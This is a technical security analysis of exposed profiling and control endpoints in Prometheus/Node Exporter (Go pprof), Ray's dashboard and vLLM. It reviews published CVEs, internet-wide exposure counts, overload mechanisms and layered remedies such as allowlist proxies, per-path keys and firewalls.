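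These figures don't carry over directly to vLLM. The simulated cloud model handled one picture at a time, each in about 27 milliseconds, and had no KV cache to fill. Counting requests was reasonable because each one needed a similar amount of work. The refusals also did less harm than they would on a chat server, where a user whose request fails gets only an error message. When the cloud refused a picture, the user still got the small model's answer, and the estimated accuracy for all normal users fell from 89.7% to 85.5%.

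On a vLLM server, the cap would have to count tokens in progress. If anonymous users could hold at most 85,000 of the 170,000 tokens in the example, logged-in users would always have room for 170 conversations of 500 tokens. Logged-in users would also need their own queue, because an anonymous request at the front of a shared queue could still block them. Normal anonymous users would compete with the attacker for the other half. Fair queuing or a cap per client could still help them if the attacker had only a few accounts.

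## Go profiling pages exposed on Prometheus servers

Operators have to measure a KV cache to notice that it is filling up, and many use Prometheus, free monitoring software that collects measurements from other programs at regular intervals, stores them and can trigger alerts. vLLM publishes its own measurements in Prometheus' format. To measure a machine's processor, memory and disk use, operators usually install Node Exporter, one of many small programs called exporters that supply measurements to Prometheus.

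An exporter often runs on the same machine as the model server. If the exporter uses up the machine's memory or processor time, the model endpoint can fail even though nobody sent the model a damaging request. If only the central Prometheus server fails, the model keeps responding, but the operator no longer gets alerts.

Prometheus and Node Exporter are written in Go, which includes a profiler called pprof. Most Prometheus components serve pprof profiles over HTTP by default, so anyone who can reach a component can make it record a profile unless the operator has set up a login.

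### How a single import publishes the profiler

A Go program can import a ready-made package with one line of code. The package can contain code that runs automatically when the program starts. The source file for pprof's web pages (Go, 2010) uses this to add the pages to a default list of web addresses that the whole program shares. If the program's public web server uses that list, it serves the profiles on the same port as its ordinary pages. The developer doesn't have to call a function or change a setting.

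The blog post *Your pprof is showing* warns that the import may be hidden in a library, or that a developer may add it for debugging and forget to remove it. Code scanners can find the import, much as a public rule found the risky function in Triton. BoostSecurity's *Profiling endpoint automatically exposed on /debug/pprof* documents one such rule, G108, but describes the problem as an information leak rather than a way to overload the server.

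### What each profile costs

A CPU profile shows which functions use the most CPU time. According to felixge's *The Busy Developer's Guide to Go Profiling, Tracing and Observability*, the operating system interrupts the program after every 10 milliseconds of CPU time, and the profiler records which functions are running. A program that keeps eight cores busy is therefore interrupted 800 times a second, while an idle program is almost never interrupted. The recording lasts 30 seconds unless the client chooses another duration.

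A heap profile shows which functions allocated the memory in use. Go samples allocations continuously, so a request for a heap profile mainly makes the program write out records it already has. But a client can also request the change in memory use over a period. The program then collects one profile, keeps it in memory until the period ends, collects a second and subtracts the first. Each waiting client adds another stored profile.

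A trace records when each task in the program starts, waits and continues. It lasts one second by default. Tracing used to take 10% to 20% of processor time in many applications, but improvements in Go 1.21 cut this to 1% or 2% (Knyszek, 2024, *More powerful Go execution traces*). A trace can reach a few hundred megabytes. Go sends it to the client without saving it on the server, so it uses network capacity but can't fill the disk.

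A fourth kind of profile, which lists what every goroutine is doing, has the best-documented harm. Goroutines are Go's lightweight tasks, and a busy server can have hundreds of thousands of them. Go used to pause the whole program while it went through them all, so that the list would be consistent. dpolansky (2019), in *runtime*, tested taking these profiles almost continuously. The longest delay to other work was 344 milliseconds with 100,000 goroutines and 2.4 seconds with a million. Go 1.19 replaced the long pause with two short ones whose length does not depend on the number of goroutines. rhysh, who made the change, notes in *runtime* that each profile now takes more processor time in total.

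These pauses were probably never a serious problem for Node Exporter. According to felixge's guide, the old pause lasted 1 to 10 microseconds per goroutine, so a program with 100 goroutines would have stopped for at most a millisecond.

Profiling uses few resources in ordinary use. Grafana Labs' *Continuous profiling in production* (2026) reports that running a profiler continuously takes a low single-digit percentage of processor time and usually less than 50 MB of memory per pod (a group of containers that Kubernetes manages together). Grafana Labs sells a profiling service, so it has an interest in a low figure, but it also describes how to check the result by running the same load with the profiler on and off. Go's official guidance also calls profiling safe in production, but it gives no figure for the overhead and recommends measuring it first. In *net/http/pprof,runtime/pprof*, a user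 asked for a figure and noted that people tend to cite 5%, which comes from Google's profiling service.

All of these figures are for a developer taking profiles at a normal rate. For CPU profiles and traces, they also roughly indicate the load a stranger could cause, because Go allows only one recording of each kind at a time. Go doesn't limit heap profiles this way, and it sets no maximum duration for any profile.

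### What Aqua Security counted and what it crashed

In December 2024, the cloud security company Aqua Security published a study of these pages, *300,000+ Prometheus Servers and Exporters Exposed to DoS Attacks*. It reports about 296,000 exporters and 40,000 Prometheus servers that anyone could reach over the internet. The counts come from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices.

The researchers then sent many simultaneous profile requests to their own test installations. When Node Exporter ran directly on a machine, the whole machine became unreachable. On Amazon's EC2 cloud service, they lost contact with the host and had to reboot it. When Node Exporter ran in a Kubernetes pod, the requests repeatedly crashed the pod, and Kubernetes used up resources restarting it.

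The study does not explain why the damage was greater without Kubernetes, but memory limits are a likely reason. Some of the pods failed because they ran out of memory. A pod can have a memory limit, and Kubernetes kills the pod if it exceeds it. A program running directly on a machine can usually keep taking memory until other programs fail too.

The study doesn't establish that all 336,000 systems were open to such attacks, although its title suggests they were. A Shodan entry shows only that a server responded like Prometheus or an exporter, and Aqua Security doesn't report checking how many of these servers also served the profiling pages. Some exporters aren't Go programs and have no pprof, some operators block the pages in a reverse proxy, and some entries may be decoys. The earlier search in *Your pprof is showing* requested the profiling page itself and counted only servers that returned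 it. It found at least 69 addresses on one port and 70 on another before complaints from cloud providers ended the search. Those results show that the page was open, but not that requests to it could bring down the server.

Aqua Security also gives no measurements for its crash tests, which it ran on what it calls a standard virtual machine. It states neither the machine's memory nor the number of requests that crashed it. A server with eight GPUs normally has hundreds of gigabytes of system memory and dozens of processor cores, so requests that crash a small cloud machine might barely slow it. The detailed results are all for Node Exporter, so they are weak evidence of how the 40,000 Prometheus servers would behave. Prometheus is a larger program and often runs on larger machines.

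### Newer and older counts

As of September 2026, Bitsight's *Prometheus Node Exporter Global Footprint* lists the ten most common versions of Node Exporter that the company's internet scanner found, which total about 209,500 observations. Version 1.9.1 accounts for 69% of them, and it came out in 2025, after Aqua Security's study. So in most of these cases, the owners installed or updated Node Exporter after the study's warning and still left it open.

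The software company JFrog had earlier counted unsecured Prometheus servers twice, according to Security Affairs. JFrog (2021) has since added a note saying the numbers will have changed but open servers remain common.

| Year | Source | Search tool | Systems counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | JFrog | Shodan | Prometheus servers | 27,000 |
| 2021 | JFrog | ZoomEye | Prometheus servers | 43,000 |
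| 2024 | Aqua Security | Shodan | Prometheus servers | 40,000 |
| 2024 | Aqua Security | Shodan | Exporters of all kinds | 296,000 |
| 2026 | Bitsight | Its own scanner | Node Exporter, ten versions | 209,500 |

The two Shodan counts of Prometheus servers suggest growth of about half between 2021 and 2024, although the searches may have differed. The later figure of 209,500 leaves out all other exporters, so the drop from 296,000 is not evidence of improvement. The two search tools gave very different results for the same year, so switching tools can easily hide a real trend.

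### The warnings from 2019 and 2020

Aqua Security mentions two earlier warnings. The first concerned Kubernetes, which runs a program called the kubelet on every machine it manages. Rapid7 (2019) describes CVE-2019-11248, a flaw that exposed the kubelet's profiling pages on a health-check port that required no login. The pages could reveal internal memory addresses and settings, or allow "limited denial of service". The flaw is rated medium severity, and the default configuration did not expose the pages. Kubernetes' developers fixed it in versions 1.12.10, 1.13.8, 1.14.4 and 1.15.0. A later proposal, *Add support to disable /debug/pprof and /debug/flags/v endpoint*, was to add a way to switch the pages off altogether.

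The second warning came from Cure53, a German security company that examined Node Exporter for ten days in the summer of 2020. Heiderich, Weißer and Kobeissi (2020), in *Security-Review Report node_exporter 07.2020*, rated the open profiling pages as a low risk because the traces and memory maps might help an attacker who had also found a more serious flaw. They listed the pages among general weaknesses and did not mention overload, although they reported two other ways to make Node Exporter fail. They recommended disabling the profiler or letting users disable it.

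The auditors seem not to have considered overload, so the audit is weak evidence that it was a minor risk. They wrote that outsiders could control only one parameter, the choice of measurements, but the pages for CPU profiles and traces also accepted a duration. Aqua Security's example used timed heap profiles, which Go added in version 1.15, released the month after the audit.

### Whether the default is a flaw

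When Aqua Security reported its findings, Prometheus' security team replied: "Supporting good production practices trumps protecting users from gross misconfigurations." The team considers it a mistake to put any part of Prometheus on the internet. Prometheus' *Security model* lists the profiling pages among those that should stay off public networks. It also warns that requests can easily overload a server, so overload alone doesn't count as a vulnerability to report privately. The maintainers welcome a public fix if a program allocates memory based on an unchecked number from a client, as Triton did. They generally don't want reports about missing limits, which would include pprof's lack of a maximum duration.

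Many users agree with the maintainers. In the forum thread *Prometheus enables the pprof debug tool by default. How to disable pprof?*, a respondent calls the profiler no more or less sensitive than the rest of Prometheus' web interface. The ordinary interface can be riskier than the profiler. Pushgateway, a component that accepts measurements from short-lived programs, lets anyone who can reach it change or delete those measurements. An operator who blocks only the profiling pages might wrongly conclude that the other pages are safe to publish.

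Aqua Security points out that, in practice, hundreds of thousands of systems are open despite the advice, and that requests to a page few operators use can take the whole machine offline. At the time of the study, no setting turned the pages off, and one suggestion in the forum was to edit the source code and rebuild the program. The public demonstration of Prometheus' *Node Exporter* runs version 1.10.2, one of the three most common versions in Bitsight's count, and still offers profiles.

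Below the warning against public access, the documentation also presumes that "untrusted users have access" to Prometheus' web interface. This probably means that operators should not rely on the data staying secret, but a reader could take it as permission to leave the server open.

The maintainers' argument is stronger for the Prometheus server than for Node Exporter. Anyone who can reach the server can already send it database queries that use a lot of resources, so the profiler may add little risk. Node Exporter's ordinary page only returns a preset collection of measurements, but its profiler lets strangers start a task and choose how long it runs.

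Someone could settle much of this by measuring the processor time and peak memory that each kind of profile uses on a machine of known size, first for one request and then for many at once. The same test should cover the ordinary metrics page and, on a Prometheus server, a demanding query. If many simultaneous heap profiles used about as much memory as the same number of ordinary requests, the profiler would need no special treatment, but if they used a hundred times as much, leaving it on by default would be hard to defend, at least in Node Exporter. Aqua Security showed that profile requests can take down a small machine but did not report whether ordinary requests could have done the same.

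### Closing or limiting the pages

A Go developer can move the profiler to a second web server within the same program. The public server gets its own list of addresses containing only the pages meant for users. The second server listens on a port that accepts connections only from the same machine, so developers must log in to that machine to take a profile. If the public server still uses Go's default list, the profiles appear on both servers, even though the second port is restricted to local connections.

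Prometheus operators can't make this change without building the program themselves, but they can block the profiling addresses in a reverse proxy. They can also use a firewall to allow only the machine that collects Node Exporter's measurements to reach its port. The developers of SiteRM, software for managing research networks, recommend this firewall restriction in their documentation, although they don't consider the profiling pages a vulnerability.

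Prometheus and most exporters also support a login. In Node Exporter, the login applies to the whole web server, so it protects the profiles as well as the measurements. The operator should combine it with encryption, because otherwise the password crosses the network in readable form. Password checks are deliberately slow to make guessing harder, so a flood of wrong passwords could still use enough processor time to burden a small machine. A firewall avoids this by blocking strangers before the server checks a password.

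Limits help if someone gets past these barriers, or if a colleague's script requests too many profiles. The program should allow only one profile at a time, including heap profiles, and refuse further requests immediately, because making them wait would let the queue grow. Someone who took profiles without a break would then probably use only a few percent of processor time, about as much as Grafana Labs' permanent profiling, but could still keep developers from taking their own profiles.

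A maximum duration, such as 60 seconds, would stop one client from occupying the profiler for hours. Go once had such a limit by accident, because it refused any profile longer than the web server's time limit for sending a response. A server with a 3-second limit could not produce a 30-second profile. Users objected in *net/http/pprof*, and Go now extends the time limit by the requested duration, to 33 seconds in this example. This change removed the only maximum that some servers had, although a recording still ends early if the client disconnects.

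If these measures fail, a memory limit on the exporter, like the one Red Hat suggests for vLLM, can keep the model server running.

Developers can also leave the pages off until someone needs them. AWS's *pprofDisabled* describes a setting that does this by default in Amazon's managed version of InfluxDB, another database for measurements. A developer who needs a profile has to turn the pages on first, and the fault may disappear before then.

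## Profiling and control endpoints in Ray and vLLM

Ray is an open-source framework from Anyscale that spreads AI work, such as training a model or serving it to users, over many machines. Before version 2.8.1, anyone who could reach one of Ray's profiling pages could run any command on the machine that served it. Go's profiling pages are less dangerous because they only let a stranger slow a program down or learn about its internals. The vLLM server has a profiler and addresses that pause the model or replace its weights, none of which require the server's API key.

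### How a profile request became a system command

Ray manages a cluster of machines and has a web dashboard for monitoring them. The dashboard can also record which functions of a running program use the most processor time. To do this, it starts py-spy, a separate Python profiler, and passes it values from the user's request, such as how long to record.

A program can start another program by giving the operating system a list of separate values, or by passing a single line of text to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Values in the list remain plain values whatever characters they contain, but a shell reads certain characters as the end of one command and the start of the next. If the program puts a stranger's input into that line without checking it, the stranger can add a command of their own. SentinelOne's *CVE-2023-6019* traces the Ray flaw to this kind of mistake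 in how the dashboard processed profiling requests.

The added command ran with the dashboard's permissions. An attacker could read data, fill the disk or stop every program the dashboard's account controlled, without overloading the profiler. Red Hat's *CVE-2023-6019* rates the flaw at 9.8 out of 10 and says the attacker's activity may appear to come from the application. According to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), exploiting the flaw required no login, and Ray 2.8.1 fixed it.

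Requiring a login would have blocked people without accounts, but anyone with an account could still have injected commands. The proper fix is to pass values separately from the command and accept only expected ones. Ray's documentation now lists three output formats for CPU profiles and a maximum duration, 60 seconds by default. The dashboard rejects requests for longer profiles, but this limit alone does not stop a client from requesting another profile as soon as one ends.

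### Whether the missing login was a flaw

The profiling flaw was one of five that security researchers published in November 2023. Anyscale reported in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that it had fixed four of them, but it called them bugs rather than vulnerabilities. Ray is designed to run whatever code its users send, so anyone who could exploit the profiling page could already have submitted the same command as an ordinary job. In Anyscale's view, operators have to protect a cluster by keeping untrusted machines from reaching it.

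That reasoning holds if the whole dashboard is open, but not if an operator blocks job submission in a reverse proxy and lets colleagues view the rest. Those colleagues could still have run code through the profiling page.

The fifth report, CVE-2023-48022, was about the lack of any login, which Anyscale did not consider a bug. Anyscale had chosen not to add a login because users might rely on it and neglect their network security, though it promised to add one as an extra layer. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* gives the flaw a score of 9.8 and marks it as disputed. Because of the dispute, owners who wanted to fix the problem had no version to upgrade to. Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) called Anyscale's advice on the dashboards "inconclusive".

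In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) of Oligo Security reply that many users ignore the warning about untrusted networks. They found more than 200,000 Ray servers open to the internet, some of them decoys. They describe the growth since early 2024 both as tenfold and as a rise from a few thousand servers. These figures don't match, so the size of the growth is uncertain.

The attacks they observed are stronger evidence. In November 2025, criminals were submitting jobs to open clusters to mine cryptocurrency, using only about 60% of the processors to avoid notice. On a cluster with 100 cores, that leaves 40 for other work, so a job that could use all 100 takes 2.5 times as long. On one cluster, 23.9 GB of GPU memory was in use while Ray's dashboard reported no GPU activity, which the researchers attribute to a hidden miner. The criminals used job submission as Anyscale had designed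 it, so fixing the profiling page did not protect these clusters, but requiring a login would have.

*CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, an Anyscale blog post (Saglam, 2026), explains how a malicious web page could send a job to Ray through a developer's own browser, even if nobody else could connect to the developer's laptop. Ray refused requests whose header identified a browser, but Firefox and Safari let a page's script change that header. The researchers who found the flaw combined this with DNS rebinding, which makes a browser treat the attacker's site and the local dashboard as the same site. On 17 August 2026, CISA listed the flaw as exploited and gave federal agencies three days to fix it. Ray 2.52.0 had fixed the flaw nine months earlier.

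### Ray's login, release by release

Version 2.52.0 also introduced a login that uses an authentication token as a single password for the whole cluster. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) announced that it would ship as "an opt-out", meaning on by default, but it was off by default. Someone who read only the announcement could have upgraded and wrongly believed that the cluster now required a login. The security company VulnCheck treated the default as a flaw in its own right, with a score of 9.3, and Miggo describes it under its identifier in *CVE-2025-34351*.

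| Ray release | Login |
|---|---|
| Before 2.52 | Not available |
| 2.52 to 2.58 | Available, off by default |
| 2.59 | On by default for local clusters, with an exception |
| 2.61 | On by default for every cluster |

The exception in 2.59 applies to clusters that a user starts from the command line. If the machine has no token, Ray starts the cluster without a login and writes an easily missed warning to the log. According to Ray's development documentation, from 2.61 the same command fails until the user creates a token.

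Many Ray clusters probably still run without a login. pepy.tech's *ray* download statistics page lists 2.59.0, released on 2 October 2026, as the latest version. The eight most downloaded versions of the preceding quarter ranged from 2.53.0 to 2.58.0 and made up 53.5% of downloads, and all of them leave the login off by default. These figures are a rough guide to what people run, because they include downloads by automated test systems and 2.59.0 had been out for only part of the quarter.

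The token keeps strangers out, but anyone who holds it can run any code, so one colleague can still take all the processors. The token never expires, and it is sent in plain text unless the operator adds encryption. Network isolation is therefore still useful, and in 2026 Saglam called isolation and login "complementary controls". Red Hat applies both by default to every Ray cluster in OpenShift AI 3.0.

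### What vLLM's API key leaves open

vLLM has had a login of sorts for longer, in the form of an optional API key, but the server checks the key only on some addresses. It looks at how the path begins, the path being the part of a web address after the server's name. In the security guide for release 0.26, vLLM lists three protected prefixes: /v1, /v2 and /inference. The chat address starts with /v1, so it requires the key. Addresses with other beginnings respond without one.

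One of these is /invocations, which vLLM provides for compatibility with Amazon's SageMaker service. It runs the same functions as the protected addresses, so a stranger can use the model without the key. The scoring function is available at both /v1/score, which requires the key, and /score, which doesn't. An operator who tests only the chat address gets the expected error and may conclude that the whole server is protected.

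Other open endpoints control the server. A request to /pause stops text generation for everyone, /abort_requests discards answers in progress, and /update_weights can change how the model behaves. These functions are useful in reinforcement learning, where a training program has the model write answers, adjusts the model's weights and loads the new ones into the server, but a public chat service doesn't need them.

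Limits on input size, tokens or concurrent requests don't block a call to /pause, because the request is tiny and needs no GPU time. Even a rate limit of one request per minute would allow it. The operator can restart generation through /resume, but the attacker can then pause it again. Monitoring that only checks whether the server responds may miss the problem, since the networking code can keep working while the model is idle.

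Setting one environment variable turns on vLLM's development mode, which adds more endpoints that require no API key. Callers can use them to put the model to sleep, empty its caches or call any method of the engine. vLLM's guide labels the last of these "extremely dangerous". A developer who only wants to see the server's configuration has to turn on the same mode, which exposes all of these functions.

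Triton lets operators set separate credentials for different groups of functions, so a customer's password for running a model need not also allow the customer to unload it. This is a better design than vLLM's, in which the key gives access to every endpoint it protects. If a vLLM operator has allowed clients to load and unload adapters (small add-ons that change a model's behaviour), any customer with the key can do so.

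### What changed between releases 0.13 and 0.26

The guides for releases 0.13, 0.20 and 0.26 show slow progress on the key and much more on the warnings.

| | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefixes that require the key | /v1 | /v1 | /v1, /v2, /inference |
| Listed addresses that run a model without the key | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Listed control addresses without the key | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| How to turn on the profiler | Environment variables | Start-up option | Start-up option |
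| Advice on limiting the number of answers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Warnings about plugins and the gRPC port | No | No | Yes |

The number of open addresses that run a model stayed at six because vLLM protected one, /inference/v1/generate, while another, /generative_scoring, joined the list. This is likely to happen again because the server checks by prefix, which leaves any new function open unless its path starts with a protected prefix. If the server instead required the key everywhere except on a short list of addresses, such as the health check, an address that developers forgot about would still be protected.

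The rise from three control addresses to nine may partly reflect more complete documentation. Three of the nine only report information, such as whether generation is paused. The older guides describe the control addresses as always enabled, but according to the 0.26 guide, they are enabled only on servers whose model can generate text, which includes chat servers.

The guide for 0.26 also contradicts itself. It lists /inference/v1/generate as protected, but later includes it among the endpoints an attacker can use without the key. The second mention is probably left over from an older edition. The guide also says in one place that /abort_requests is available on all servers that generate text, and in another that it is available only on those with a special option. An operator can settle both questions by sending requests without a key to a test server.

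All three guides warn that the API key is not enough and recommend a reverse proxy. An operator who followed that advice in the 0.13 guide would have been protected from endpoints that appeared later, as long as the proxy allowed only the endpoints the operator needed.

### How the PyTorch profiler uses up memory and disk space

vLLM does most of its calculations with the PyTorch library. PyTorch's profiler records when each operation, such as multiplying two matrices, started and how long it took on the CPU and the GPU. It can also record memory use and array sizes. Developers use the recording to see which operation delays the others.

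Py-spy and Go's processor profiler only take samples, but the PyTorch profiler records each operation, and a language model performs hundreds or thousands of them for every token. Suppose a decode step has 1,000 operations and each record takes 300 bytes. At 29 steps per second, about the normal speed of Qwen3-8B in the tests by Wang and colleagues, the recording grows like this:

29 × 1,000 × 300 bytes = 8.7 MB per second

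8.7 MB × 3,600 seconds ≈ 31 GB per hour

PyTorch normally holds the records in memory until the recording stops, then writes them to a file. A server with 64 GB of free memory would therefore run out after about two hours. Stopping the recording sooner moves the data to disk, which repeated recordings can also fill. A model spread over eight GPUs usually runs as eight processes, which could multiply the amount of data by eight.

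Recording also slows the model, because the processor has to log each operation while it prepares the next one. The slowdown is probably largest in decode, which consists of many short operations. vLLM's guides give no figure for the slowdown and no maximum duration for a recording.

In vLLM, a request to /start_profile begins a profiler recording and one to /stop_profile ends it. Neither requires the API key. An outsider who starts a recording doesn't have to send the model any prompts, because other users' requests produce the data.

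Both addresses exist only if the operator turns on profiling, and all three guides say never to do so in production. That advice is sound but hard to follow when a server is slow only under real traffic. The operator can more safely send a copy of the traffic to a separate test server and profile that one. If the operator must profile the live server, a firewall should block outsiders from both addresses, and the files should go to a disk that nothing else needs.

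### How the remedies fail

An operator can leave risky functions off by default, require a login on every path, and forward only listed addresses. Each measure protects against different mistakes. The table shows what happens to a request for vLLM's profiler if the operator relies on only one measure. The login is a single key that all customers share.

| Who sends the request | Off by default | Key on every path | Proxy with a list |
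|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger, profiler off | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| A stranger, after a developer has turned the profiler on | Accepted | Refused | Refused |
| A customer with the key, profiler on | Accepted | Accepted | Refused |
| A stranger who can bypass the proxy, profiler on | Accepted | Refused | Accepted |

Off is the best default for profilers, because a function that is off can't do any harm. But the protection ends when someone turns the profiler on, and people forget to turn it off again. This approach also can't protect functions that a service needs all the time, such as text generation.

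Requiring a login on every path fails when the key leaks or when customers share a key that also works for control functions. It also creates extra work, which tempts operators to disable it. In Ray 2.59, for example, a machine with the right token still can't join a head node that requires a login until the login is turned on for that machine too. An operator in a hurry can get the cluster running by turning the login off on every machine instead. Monitoring software also needs the token unless the operator exempts the measurements from the login, in which case anyone who can reach them can read them.

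A proxy that forwards only the paths on an allowlist handles updates better than one that blocks known dangerous paths. If a new vLLM release adds a control endpoint, the allowlist proxy blocks it by default. The list has to contain exact paths, though, because a rule that forwards everything under /v1 also exposes the endpoints for loading and unloading adapters if the operator has enabled them. Plugins can cause a similar problem because vLLM lets them take over an existing path. The proxy would then forward requests for an approved path to code the operator may never have checked.

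The proxy also doesn't protect vLLM's other ports. vLLM has an optional gRPC interface, off by default, that lets programs send it requests on a separate port with no login or encryption. The PyTorch component that coordinates processes can also open a port that accepts connections on every network interface, even when vLLM runs on a single machine. A firewall has to block these ports and direct connections to the main one.

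Ray's newer dashboard refuses any request that carries a login header if the operator has disabled Ray's login. A proxy that checks passwords and passes the header on would therefore stop working after an upgrade, until the operator configures the proxy to remove the header or turns on Ray's login.

A public vLLM chat service can combine the remedies with little effort. The proxy forwards only requests to the chat address and gives each customer a separate key, while a firewall blocks all other outside connections. Staff who need to pause the model or load new weights connect over an internal network. After each update, the operator can request every address in vLLM's guide from outside, without a key, to check that the proxy refuses each request.
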